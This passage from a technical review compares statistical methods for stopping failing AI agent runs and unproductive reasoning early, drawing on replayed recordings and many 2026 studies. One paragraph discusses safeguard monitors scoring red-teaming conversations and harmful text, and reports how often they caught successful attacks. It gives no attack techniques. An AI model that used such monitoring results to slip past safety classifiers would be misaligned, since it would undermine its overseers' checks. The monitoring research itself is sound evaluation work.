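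The classifiers also learn from trajectory length, which is not in the scores. The one for step 8 trains only on trajectories that lasted at least eight steps. If 60% of all trajectories succeed but only 30% of those that reach step 8 do, the ratio at step 8 is 3.5 even when the scores are pure noise. A threshold on the verifier's latest score does not adjust for length, so part of any advantage for e-valuator may come from this use of length.

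### E-valuator's results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and one model that reasons in steps, Claude Sonnet 4. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success after each tool call, or Math-Shepherd, the older process reward model that Ma and colleagues also tried to correct. They calibrated on 20% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

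| Dataset | Task | Agent | Verifier | Verifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Math-Shepherd | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several searches | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
| AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Math-Shepherd | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
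| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | Math-Shepherd | 0.59 |

These are weak verifiers, and because the AUCs pool all the problems in a dataset, some of that modest ranking ability may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. E-valuator kept false alarms below the target on all six datasets, and no other method that did so had higher power. The results on HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, show the differences most clearly:

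| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from held-out successes | 12% | 36% |
| Verifier's score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |

The gap between 78% and 36% overstates the benefit of combining scores, because the two rules ran at different false-alarm rates. The second and third rows are both thresholds on the same raw score. Choosing between those two thresholds at random for each trajectory, with suitable weights, could give a false-alarm rate of 31% and a power of about 55%. At equal false-alarm rates, e-valuator's lead is therefore at most 23 percentage points, which is still large.

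The calibrated threshold's false alarm rate probably fell so far below its target because of ties. A language model asked for a probability tends to write round numbers, so many trajectories share the same lowest score, and a threshold must flag all of them or none. E-valuator's classifiers combine several scores into a finer scale, which lets its false alarm rate get closer to the target. Adding a little random noise to the raw scores would also break the ties, without accumulating evidence across steps.

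Stopping failing attempts early should also save tokens. On MATH, e-valuator kept 86% of the original accuracy (49% of problems solved instead of 57%) with 84% of the tokens, while the thresholds on verifier scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy. But cancelling a random 16% of attempts before they start would keep 84% of the correct answers with 84% of the tokens. E-valuator barely beats random cancellation, and the thresholds do worse than it because they discard good attempts after generating nearly all of their tokens. E-valuator's best result on any of the datasets was 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens, a more useful margin over random cancellation.

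Many of the alarms on MATH came immediately after the first step, when e-valuator has only one score. At that point, e-valuator just compares the score with a threshold chosen specifically for step 1.

### One threshold on the latest score

Schirmer and colleagues raise an alarm the first time the latest score falls below a fixed level. They set the level either by conformal risk control, which limits false alarms on average, or by an upper confidence bound, which limits them with high probability. Their comparison includes e-valuator with a held-out threshold and with Ville's threshold, and they give every monitor the same scores and calibration data.

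For mathematics, the methods monitored solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by Mistral-7B-Instruct, which got 26% right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored each step. The single threshold with the confidence bound had about the same power as e-valuator with a held-out threshold. Both kept the false alarm rate within the target, but e-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded the target on Mistral's solutions when it was set at 5% or 10%. The single thresholds caught wrong solutions about halfway through on average, and the versions of e-valuator caught them much later.

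The experiments on harmful text used two datasets. On FineHarm, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Streaming Content Monitor scored each response token by token. The single thresholds had the highest power, close to 100%, and again raised alarms earlier. The other dataset contains conversations in which people hired by Anthropic tried to get a language model to misbehave and rated how well they succeeded. Llama Guard, a safeguard model, scored each conversation after every turn. On this dataset, e-valuator with a held-out threshold caught more of the successful attacks than any other method, but the scores were less informative and power levelled off below 80%.

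The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. Schirmer and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment using the lowest token log-probability in each step instead of the PRM's output. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, power was above 90% with the PRM and about 50% with log-probabilities, whichever of the four rules they used. Raising alarms at random at the same rate would give a power of about 30%. A measure based on the whole next-token distribution did no better than the log-probability.

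Schirmer and colleagues also set the single threshold to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. At a low miss rate, false alarms were more frequent on Claude's solutions than on Mistral's. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct answers, but the false-alarm rate is calculated only over correct answers, so a larger share of them would not by itself raise it. A more likely reason is that a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. Claude's few failures also leave less data for setting the threshold.

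### Why the results differ

The calibrated threshold that did badly in the e-valuator experiments is nearly the same monitor as the one that did well in experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, so the difference in results must come mostly from the scores and the data.

Qwen's PRM was much better at its task than the verifiers in the table above. If scores are normally distributed, its power of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 30% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90. This AUC is for the worst score in a whole trajectory, while the table's AUCs are averages over steps, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. When one low score already identifies most failures, earlier scores add little information.

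A sequential test can improve more on a weak score than on a strong one, provided that the weak score's errors differ from step to step. If a verifier with an AUC of 0.65 judges the same trajectory four times with independent errors, averaging the four scores raises the AUC to about 0.78. If it misjudges the same line each time, averaging does not help. All the verifiers in both papers had access to the earlier steps, so they differ in how fully their latest score takes those steps into account. Llama Guard had the whole conversation at every turn, and e-valuator still improved on its latest score.

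The best way to combine step scores also depends on how errors are spread across steps. A solution is wrong if any step is wrong, so the lowest step score is a natural statistic for a PRM that judges steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares several ways to turn step scores into one score for a finished run. Using only the most abnormal step was best, or tied for best, on just 3 of 13 datasets. Averaging the three most abnormal steps often did better on arithmetic, where a wrong answer disturbs several steps slightly. Using only the most abnormal step still worked well on agent tasks, where a step in which the agent gives up usually stands out. The differences were small, with AUC gains of up to 0.04 on most datasets.

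Combining scores also requires more data. E-valuator must fit a classifier for each step, and few trajectories reach the later steps. It then sets its threshold with only half of the calibration set. For a 5% target, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate of 4.5% with 99.5% confidence, which requires at least 116 successes in that half. A single threshold at 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 in total. On MATH, which supplied 5,000 trajectories, e-valuator's results became noticeably more variable when only 100 were used for calibration. Schirmer and colleagues do not report how many calibration trajectories they used. Their data would also make the classifiers hard to fit. Claude fails on one problem in ten, so 200 calibration solutions would leave about ten failures in the half used for training. On FineHarm, where each token is a step, e-valuator would need a classifier for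 every token position.

### Delay among the failures that were caught

Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over caught failures, so a monitor can look slower because it catches more of them. Suppose monitor A catches half of all failures, each 40% of the way through. Monitor B catches the same failures at the same points, plus another 30% of all failures at the 90% mark. B's average delay is about 59%, compared with 40% for A.

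| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 50% | 80% |
| Average delay, caught failures only | 40% | 59% |
| Average delay, missed failures counted as 100% | 70% | 67% |

Monitor B never detects a failure later than monitor A, but it appears much slower by the usual average, which leaves out missed failures. If each missed failure is counted as a full trajectory, B appears faster than A. This average also measures the share of work on failing attempts that an operator would still pay for.

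This effect may explain some of the delay on the red-teaming conversations, where e-valuator caught more attacks but caught them later. It can't explain the result on FineHarm, where the single thresholds caught more responses and still caught them earlier. On mathematics the power was similar, so most of the difference in delay there is probably real. A single very low score sets off a threshold at once, while a classifier that has learned to weigh several scores may not raise an alarm until later scores are also low.

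Sadhuka and colleagues report the opposite order. With a 30% target on MATH, e-valuator flagged failures after 5.5 steps on average, and the other rules took at least 6.8. These averages are over unsuccessful trajectories. If they include trajectories that a rule never flagged, higher power shortens the average, and both papers could be right about the delay because they would be measuring different things.

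### How long a failure lasts

Accumulating evidence helps only when a fault affects several steps. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) measured how much the number of steps matters by causing faults in agents at known moments, including loops, series of tool errors, drift away from the goal and corrupted tool results. One monitor used a recurrent network to predict the measurements at each step, such as which tool the agent called and how long it took, and fed the prediction errors into a CUSUM. The other kept no memory of earlier steps and measured how far each step was from the average healthy step.

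Over 1,002 runs with a fault, the CUSUM monitor's lead in the share of faults detected depended on how long the run continued after the onset:

| Steps remaining after the onset | Lead of the CUSUM monitor |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

On two datasets of short runs, a memoryless monitor ranked the runs better than the sequential one, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.67 against 0.78 and 0.56. The experiment changed the score and the accumulation together, so the recurrent network may account for part of the difference in either direction.

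The long failures on which accumulation helps may be uncommon. Dubey also ran both monitors on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group. Of its 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, and neither monitor detected any of these. Only 7% continued for nine steps or more, and the CUSUM monitor detected 51% of those, compared with 17% for the memoryless monitor.

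### Stopping a model that is reasoning in vain

Related experiments use the same statistics to save computation. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a question that has no answer or is beyond its ability. An operator wants to stop such attempts while rarely interrupting the others.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, count phrases such as "missing information" and "cannot determine". They kept 102 phrases that helped distinguish reasoning about ordinary grade-school problems from reasoning about versions that lacked necessary facts. Their monitor checks the count every 250 tokens using one of two rules, both of which can be calibrated on answerable questions alone.

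The Renewal rule tests whether the phrases come faster than usual. If the gaps between them on answerable questions have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $N_t$, the number by token $t$, is approximately normal for large $t$, and the rule computes

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\,\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

If the gaps between phrases have a mean and standard deviation of 500 tokens, a normal text has about 4 phrases by token 2,000, with a standard deviation of 2. For a 5% false-alarm rate over 20 checks, the rule stops the model only when $Z_t$ exceeds 2.80, which at token 2,000 takes at least ten phrases. The false-alarm rate is approximate because the formula assumes that the gaps are independent and the correction for 20 checks assumes that the checks are independent.

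The Maxwise rule divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens so far. It then sets one threshold from the highest ratio on each of 200 answerable problems, as in the worst-score method. Xie and colleagues also applied this rule to other scores, including the model's confidence in a provisional answer. The table gives the false-alarm rate and then power, both averaged over 12 models, for a target of 5%.

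| Rule and score | Grade-school problems missing a number | Elementary problems with various defects | Competition problems missing a premise | School and college problems without their context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal, phrases | 3.8% / 70% | 2.9% / 47% | 1.1% / 71% | 0.8% / 66% |
| Maxwise, phrases | 5.4% / 71% | 5.5% / 49% | 3.2% / 73% | 2.6% / 75% |
| Maxwise, confidence | 5.1% / 37% | 2.1% / 19% | 16.7% / 62% | 20.2% / 53% |
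| Length of the text | 4.5% / 32% | 0.6% / 9% | 20.7% / 62% | 12.9% / 40% |

Changing the rule made a difference of a few points, while changing the score from confidence to phrases nearly doubled power in the first column. The comparison favours the phrases somewhat, because the researchers selected them using unanswerable questions. Both phrase rules accumulate evidence, since each uses a count over the whole prefix, so the table includes no comparison between accumulation and a memoryless score. Power is lower on elementary problems because many of those answers end before the first check at token 250.

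Stopping saved between 38% and 70% of the tokens spent on unanswerable questions. Although the thresholds came from grade-school problems, the phrases kept false alarms low on harder mathematics, but confidence and length did not. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B's activations did even worse, stopping about 40% of the answerable problems in each of the last two columns. The phrases were less useful on science questions, with a power of 25% to 32%, partly because removing the background from such a question does not always make it unanswerable.

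Some questions are answerable but too hard for the model. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) handles these with two thresholds on the model's confidence. After each paragraph of reasoning, the software makes the model give a provisional answer and measures its confidence. If confidence exceeds the upper threshold, the model stops and gives that answer. If it falls below the lower threshold, the model gives up. A fixed lower threshold would stop an attempt only if its confidence fell, so the threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the model uses more tokens. An attempt that stays at 30% confidence can continue for a while but not indefinitely.

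Held-out problems determine both thresholds. The upper one limits the share of all problems on which the model stops early with a wrong answer. The lower one limits a loss that depends on what the model would have answered later. If giving up cuts off ten possible stopping points and the answer would have been right at four of them, the loss is 0.4. This loss is less strict than the false-alarm rate, which would count the whole attempt as lost.

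Across 40 random splits with 50 calibration problems, thresholds chosen without a correction for sample size often exceeded the permitted risk, while corrected thresholds stayed within it. Wang and colleagues base the correction on Hoeffding's inequality. With 50 problems and 95% confidence, it adds 17 percentage points to the measured risk, so no threshold can meet a target below 17%. For the upper threshold, where the loss is either 0 or 1, an exact binomial bound would allow targets down to about 6%.

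The lower threshold is useful mainly when many problems are too hard for the model. In tests of Qwen3-8B on mixtures of competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the upper threshold alone gave most of the reduction in tokens when the model could solve three-quarters of the problems. When it could not solve half or more, many attempts never reached high confidence and ran to the token limit, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. The lower threshold failed when it was set on short solutions and applied to long ones, because its curve depends on the expected length.

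### Accumulation against calibrated thresholds on the same signals

Some researchers replace these thresholds with sequential tests. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a CUSUM to detect when a model has become confident. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) directly compare accumulating evidence with the thresholds of *Conformal Thinking*. Their method bets after each paragraph that a signal will exceed its own recent trend, and the model answers when the winnings reach $1/\alpha$. A second bet, that the signal will fall, determines when the model gives up.

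The experiments tested three signals on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Confidence and the entropy of the answer's first token measure the model's certainty, and stability is the number of consecutive provisional answers that agree. The table gives the share of problems solved with at most half of the usual tokens. Without early stopping, the models solved 73% of the problems.

| Signal | Threshold, early answers only | Accumulation, early answers only | Threshold, with giving up | Accumulation, with giving up |
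|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 54% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| Entropy | 55% | – | 44% | 44% |
| Confidence | 41% | – | 36% | 36% |

A dash means that accumulation could not reach that budget at any setting. Accumulation clearly wins only with stability, when the model may also give up. The calibrated thresholds there stay at 42% however many tokens the model may use, which suggests that a lower threshold fitted to 50 problems makes the model give up on too many solvable ones. When the model may answer early but not give up, accumulation's lead shrinks to 3 percentage points. At a fifth of the usual tokens, with giving up allowed, accumulation does worse than thresholds on entropy (16% against 29%) and on confidence (13% against 21%).

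Accumulation needs no calibration data here, but $\alpha$ limits only how often the method stops when the signal has no upward drift relative to its trend. A model that becomes steadily more certain of a wrong answer also produces an upward drift, so $\alpha$ does not limit the rate of wrong answers. The best signal, a count of consecutive matching answers, complicates the comparison because it is already a form of accumulation, even with a single threshold.

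## Replays of recorded agent runs: stop, restart or continue

An alarm is useful only if acting on it gives better results than leaving the agent alone. Researchers usually test this by replay. They record many agent attempts from start to finish, then calculate what a stopping rule would have done. Because they know how each attempt ended, they can tell how many tokens stopping would have saved and whether it would have cut off an attempt that later succeeded. To simulate a restart, they use another recorded attempt at the same task as the new run.

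### Probes that stop small agents early

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Ruan and colleagues tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two text-based environments. In TextCraft the agent makes an item by following recipes, and in WebShop it searches a shop for a product that fits a request. After each of the first six rounds of an attempt, a linear probe estimates the risk of failure from the model's activations at the last token of its action. The attempt ends if the estimate is above that round's threshold. The paper calls each check a gate.

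A successful attempt has to pass all six gates, and false alarms add up across them, so Ruan and colleagues choose the six thresholds together. Each gate's budget, the minimum share of successful attempts it must let through, is one of six values between 85% and 100%. The gate's threshold is the lowest one that meets this budget with 95% confidence on a calibration set.

Six possible budgets at each of six gates make 46,656 combinations. The software simulates all of them on a separate set of tasks, discards those that keep less than 92% of the successes, and picks the remaining one that saves the most tokens. The cutoff is two percentage points above the 90% target to allow for luck, since the best of so many combinations will probably do slightly worse on new tasks.

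The table gives the share of tokens saved, averaged over 20 random divisions of the tasks.

| Environment | Agent | Six gates, 90% target | Best single gate, 90% target | Six gates, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
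| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

Cancelling a random tenth of the attempts would also lose a tenth of the successes, but it would save only a tenth of the tokens. All six combinations did clearly better than random cancellation, whereas e-valuator did only slightly better on MATH.

The savings depend on when the probe becomes informative. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, its AUC is 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third, so the search can leave the early gates open and use the later ones. Giving every gate the same budget saved at most 8.3%. Part of the advantage over a single gate may come from which budgets were available. With 50 successful calibration attempts, a gate must let 47 through (94%) for 95% confidence that it passes at least 85% of successes. The lowest available budget was 85%, so a single gate could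 not lose the full 10% of successes that the target allows.

The 90% is a target, not a guarantee. In four of another 20 divisions for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the selected gates kept less than 90% of successes. Ruan and colleagues describe an optional final test on fresh data that would turn the target into a guarantee.

The gates were also stress-tested on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 attempts, and at the 90% target the gates saved 19.7% of its tokens and kept 89.1% of its successes. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106, and the gates saved 4.3% of its tokens. Its probe was still fairly informative, with an AUC of 0.76, so the small saving is more likely due to a shortage of data. A fifth of 106 successes is about 21, and with so few, a gate can't stop even one of them and still meet the 85% budget.

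### How much of this is the difficulty of the task?

A monitor can produce savings this large without being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent tried each bug ten times, fixing the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a monitor ignores what happens in each attempt and scores it by the share of attempts at that bug that failed. There are ten successes and ten failures, so the AUC compares 100 pairs.

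| Success at | Failure at | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 81 | 81 |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUC uses only the 18 pairs from the same bug, which are all ties, so it is 0.50.

This monitor would still save many rounds. Suppose that a success takes 5 rounds, a failure takes 20, and all rounds count equally. The 20 attempts then take 250 rounds, 185 of them on the hard bug. Stopping every attempt at the hard bug after one round saves 175 rounds, or 70%, and keeps nine of the ten successes. This is better than the best result in the table above, even though the monitor's score contains no information about the attempts themselves.

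Task difficulty could therefore explain much of what Ruan and colleagues found. They report only AUCs that pool all tasks. They tested each probe on tasks outside its training data, but a probe can still learn features that hard tasks share, such as a long recipe.

Their recordings could settle the question, because they include eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task. Comparing successes with failures at the same task would give the within-task AUC. Another check is to apply a probe before the agent's first action, when every attempt at a task has the same activations. Any savings from that probe would have to come from information about the task alone, and an operator could get them without starting the attempt.

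The rise in AUC from 0.59 to 0.90 on WebShop is some evidence that the probe detects more than task difficulty, since a task does not get harder from one round to the next. But the rise could also come from the agent's search results, which reveal more about the task as the attempt goes on, such as whether the shop stocks anything suitable.

Other probes on activations have performed close to chance within tasks. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, trained one on a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics problems, with 256 solutions per problem. After four tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two coding agents during their first ten turns and found average within-task AUCs of 0.509 and 0.513.

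Weak agents may be different, however. On a benchmark with 17 agents, a monitor based on the agent's behaviour had a within-task AUC of 0.83 for the weakest agent and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues tested small agents, so their probes may well detect some failing attempts. The same method would probably detect fewer failing attempts by stronger agents.

### Coding agents: chance within a task

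In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to fix problems in public software projects, which was enough data to measure this precisely. The attempts came from four combinations of language model and agent software, and many tasks had several attempts.

The main checkpoint is at 20,000 tokens. In the largest collection, 88% of the attempts still running at that point had already run a test, and a third had edited code. Simple features of the problem description gave a pooled AUC of 0.57, and adding counts of the agent's actions raised it to 0.61. Within tasks, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.50 for all four combinations.

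They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a monitor on pairs of attempts, one success and one failure at the same task, so that it could not rely on task difficulty. On 32,406 attempts, its within-task AUC was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.51). The monitor may have been a poor one, because its probabilities for new projects were less accurate than a constant 50%, which suggests that it had memorised details of its training tasks. But a much simpler regression, also trained only on differences within tasks, had the same AUC with an equally narrow interval.

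The signal grows slowly after that. In the largest collection, the within-task AUC was 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the attempts were still running. Even after an attempt had ended, the overlap between the agent's edits and the correct fix gave an AUC of only 0.62. Success may depend on details that are hard to see from outside until the final tests run.

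### Why a learned restart can still beat a random one

Srinivasan and colleagues next replayed restarts under a shared limit of 75,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, a learned rule stops the lowest-scoring half of the attempts, which leaves 55,000 tokens for a fresh attempt at the same task. For comparison, a random rule stops the same number of attempts. For one of the four combinations, the solve rate was 1.98 percentage points higher with the learned rule than with the random one, which seems to contradict a within-task AUC of 0.50.

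This happens because the learned rule restarts different tasks than the random rule does. Suppose an agent solves an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time if it continues, but only 50% and 5% of the time if it restarts, because it has fewer tokens left. A random rule that restarts half of the attempts at each task loses 15 percentage points on the easy task and 2.5 on the hard one, or 8.75 on average. A rule that restarts every attempt at the hard task and none at the easy one loses 5 points on the hard task, or 2.5 on average. It beats the random rule by 6.25 points without distinguishing between attempts at the same task, but it still does worse than never restarting.

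The general formula separates the two effects. For attempt $i$, let $v_i$ be the gain from a restart, which is the expected success of a fresh attempt minus the success of continuing. Let $D_i$ be the learned rule's probability of stopping the attempt minus the random rule's. With $n_t$ attempts at task $t$ still running at the checkpoint, $N$ attempts in all, and bars for averages within a task, the difference in solve rates is

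$$V_L - V_R = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\bar D_t\,\bar v_t \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_{i \in t}(D_i-\bar D_t)(v_i-\bar v_t)$$

The first sum comes from choosing which tasks to restart, and the second from choosing the right attempts within a task. The second sum is zero if the rule treats all attempts at a task alike. In the example, the easy task has $\bar D_t$ = −0.5 and $\bar v_t$ = −0.30, and the hard task has $\bar D_t$ = +0.5 and $\bar v_t$ = −0.05, so the first sum is 0.075 − 0.0125 = 0.0625, or 6.25 points.

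The table gives the solve rates and, in percentage points, the two parts of the learned rule's lead over the random rule.

| Agent software and model | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart | Choice of tasks | Choice of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% | +1.75 | +0.24 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% | −0.49 | +0.04 |
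| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% | −0.70 | +0.04 |

The choice of which attempts to restart contributes almost nothing in any row, while the choice of tasks can help or hurt. Restarting hard tasks discards fewer attempts that would have succeeded, but a new attempt at a hard task is also less likely to succeed. This second effect is larger in the last two rows.

### Why continuing won

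Continuing beat both kinds of restart in every row, by 4 to 10 points. Srinivasan and colleagues tested 224 configurations by varying the token limit and the share of attempts stopped. In 216 of them, continuing was better on solve rate, tokens used or both, and worse on neither. Seven were exact ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the solve rate by 0.003 points but used 376 more tokens per attempt.

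The count makes the evidence look broader than it is. Half of the configurations are random restarts, which nobody would expect to win. Half, including some of the random restarts, have limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. These leave at most 30,000 tokens for a fresh attempt, and more than 90% of attempts need more than that. The 56 learned restarts with larger limits are the informative cases, and continuing beat restarting in 55 of them.

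The within-task AUC explains most of this. If a score cannot distinguish attempts at the same task, a stopped attempt would have been as likely to succeed as a fresh one with the same token limit. Restarting then gains nothing on average and wastes the 20,000 tokens already used, which leaves fewer for the new attempt. A restart helps only when the current attempt is less likely to succeed than a fresh one with the remaining tokens. In the SWE-agent row, restarting also used slightly more tokens, 69,900 per attempt against 68,100.

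Bulut compared continuing with restarting on mathematics problems, using the same total number of tokens, and continuing did better in all nine comparisons. The choice of cases favoured continuing, because the last checkpoint in each solution already led to a right answer at least three times in four. In the same experiments, the benefit of extra tokens when starting from scratch depended on the model. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems solved rose from 0% to 79% for Ministral-3, a small model, but stayed between 10% and 12% for Gemma-4, another small model. It therefore makes sense to give Ministral-3 more tokens, while an operator could stop Gemma-4 early.

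### Stopping without a retry

An operator who only wants to spend less can stop an attempt and move on to another task. Information about difficulty is useful for this, but a monitor may be a wasteful way to get it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed an agent with 2 million tokens to spend on 500 tasks. Trying the tasks in turn solved 53 of them. Starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often, relative to their cost, solved 167. (This overstates what an operator could achieve, because the costs came from the same recordings.)

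On a second agent, adding a monitor that could stop attempts after five turns reduced the number of solved tasks by between 0.6 and 4.2, all within sampling error. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated better monitors. Stopping began to help at a within-task AUC of about 0.93 with 5 million tokens available and 0.84 with 10 million. The early monitors they tested had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

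Stopping can look better when judged by cost per solved task. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict failure from an agent's last three steps. They set the threshold on successful runs, then applied it to recorded runs by two stronger agents, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro are sets of real software problems. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

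| Tasks and agent | Successes kept | Change in cost per solved task | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% | −5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% | −45% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% | −36% |

The savings in the last row are worthwhile for anyone who can accept losing one success in twelve. The third row loses more than a quarter of the successes, so its savings are worthwhile only if solved tasks aren't too valuable. The monitor's AUC was only between 0.56 and 0.64, and each agent tried each task once, so the savings may again come from giving up on hard tasks that use a lot of compute.

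The monitor's own cost also matters. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the Sonnet runs on Verified, with an AUC of 0.75. But its judgements cost $127 over 425 runs, compared with $0.44 for the small models, and raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

### Agents that judge their own chances

A simpler approach is to use the agent itself as the monitor. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five frontier models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. They then returned to each turn and asked the same model either to estimate how much more it would need to spend or to declare the task impossible.

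The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Stopping at the first "impossible" nevertheless saved a good deal:

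| Model | Share of failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The last column counts checks rather than runs, so the share of successful runs stopped is probably higher. Overall success rates fell by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a 4.2-point fall means losing about one success in twelve. The savings also leave out the cost of asking the question at every turn, which could be large, given what the judges cost in the StopLoss experiments.

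*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports similarly late recognition across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through a run, none of the five measures of the agent's uncertainty had an average AUC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85 only when the run was complete. Combining the stated confidence values over time helped little. The best of six methods for doing so used the lowest value so far, which is equivalent to applying a plain threshold to the latest value.

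### Keeping the work already done

The restarts in the coding replays discard everything the agent has done. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a restart keeps the agent's changes to the code. The monitor is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that takes the problem description and the last eight steps as input. It is trained on the final outcome and on how many of the initially failing tests the unfinished code passes. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

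After an alarm, the agent continues until it has gone five steps without editing, so that no edit is left half finished. A new attempt then begins with no record of the earlier conversation. The old edits are available as a patch, which the restarted agent can inspect, apply or discard. This is meant to save useful code without passing on the reasoning that may have caused the agent's errors.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent and a target false-alarm rate of 25%, this raised the share of problems solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. A cold restart after the same alarms reached 66.8%. The reported rates imply the following numbers for every 1,000 runs, of which the monitor stops 388:

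| | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed, now succeed (of 228) | 46 | 66 |
| Would have succeeded, now fail (of 160) | 44 | 14 |
| Net change in problems solved | +2 | +52 |
| Additional tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The cold restarts test whether the monitor's alarms contain information about the particular attempt. Each fresh attempt had a full budget, so if the alarms contained no such information, gains and losses would be equal on average. There were 46 gains and 44 losses. The monitor did raise alarms mostly on runs that would fail, but apparently because it detected hard problems. With two other agents, cold restarts gained between 1.4 and 2.6 points, which may reflect some information about the attempt. With 500 test runs per agent, each point is only five runs.

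The saved edits therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. Of the 50 additional problems solved per 1,000 runs, 30 come from attempts that the monitor should not have stopped and 20 from attempts that would have failed. A false alarm does much less harm when the work is saved, so the operator can use a more sensitive threshold.

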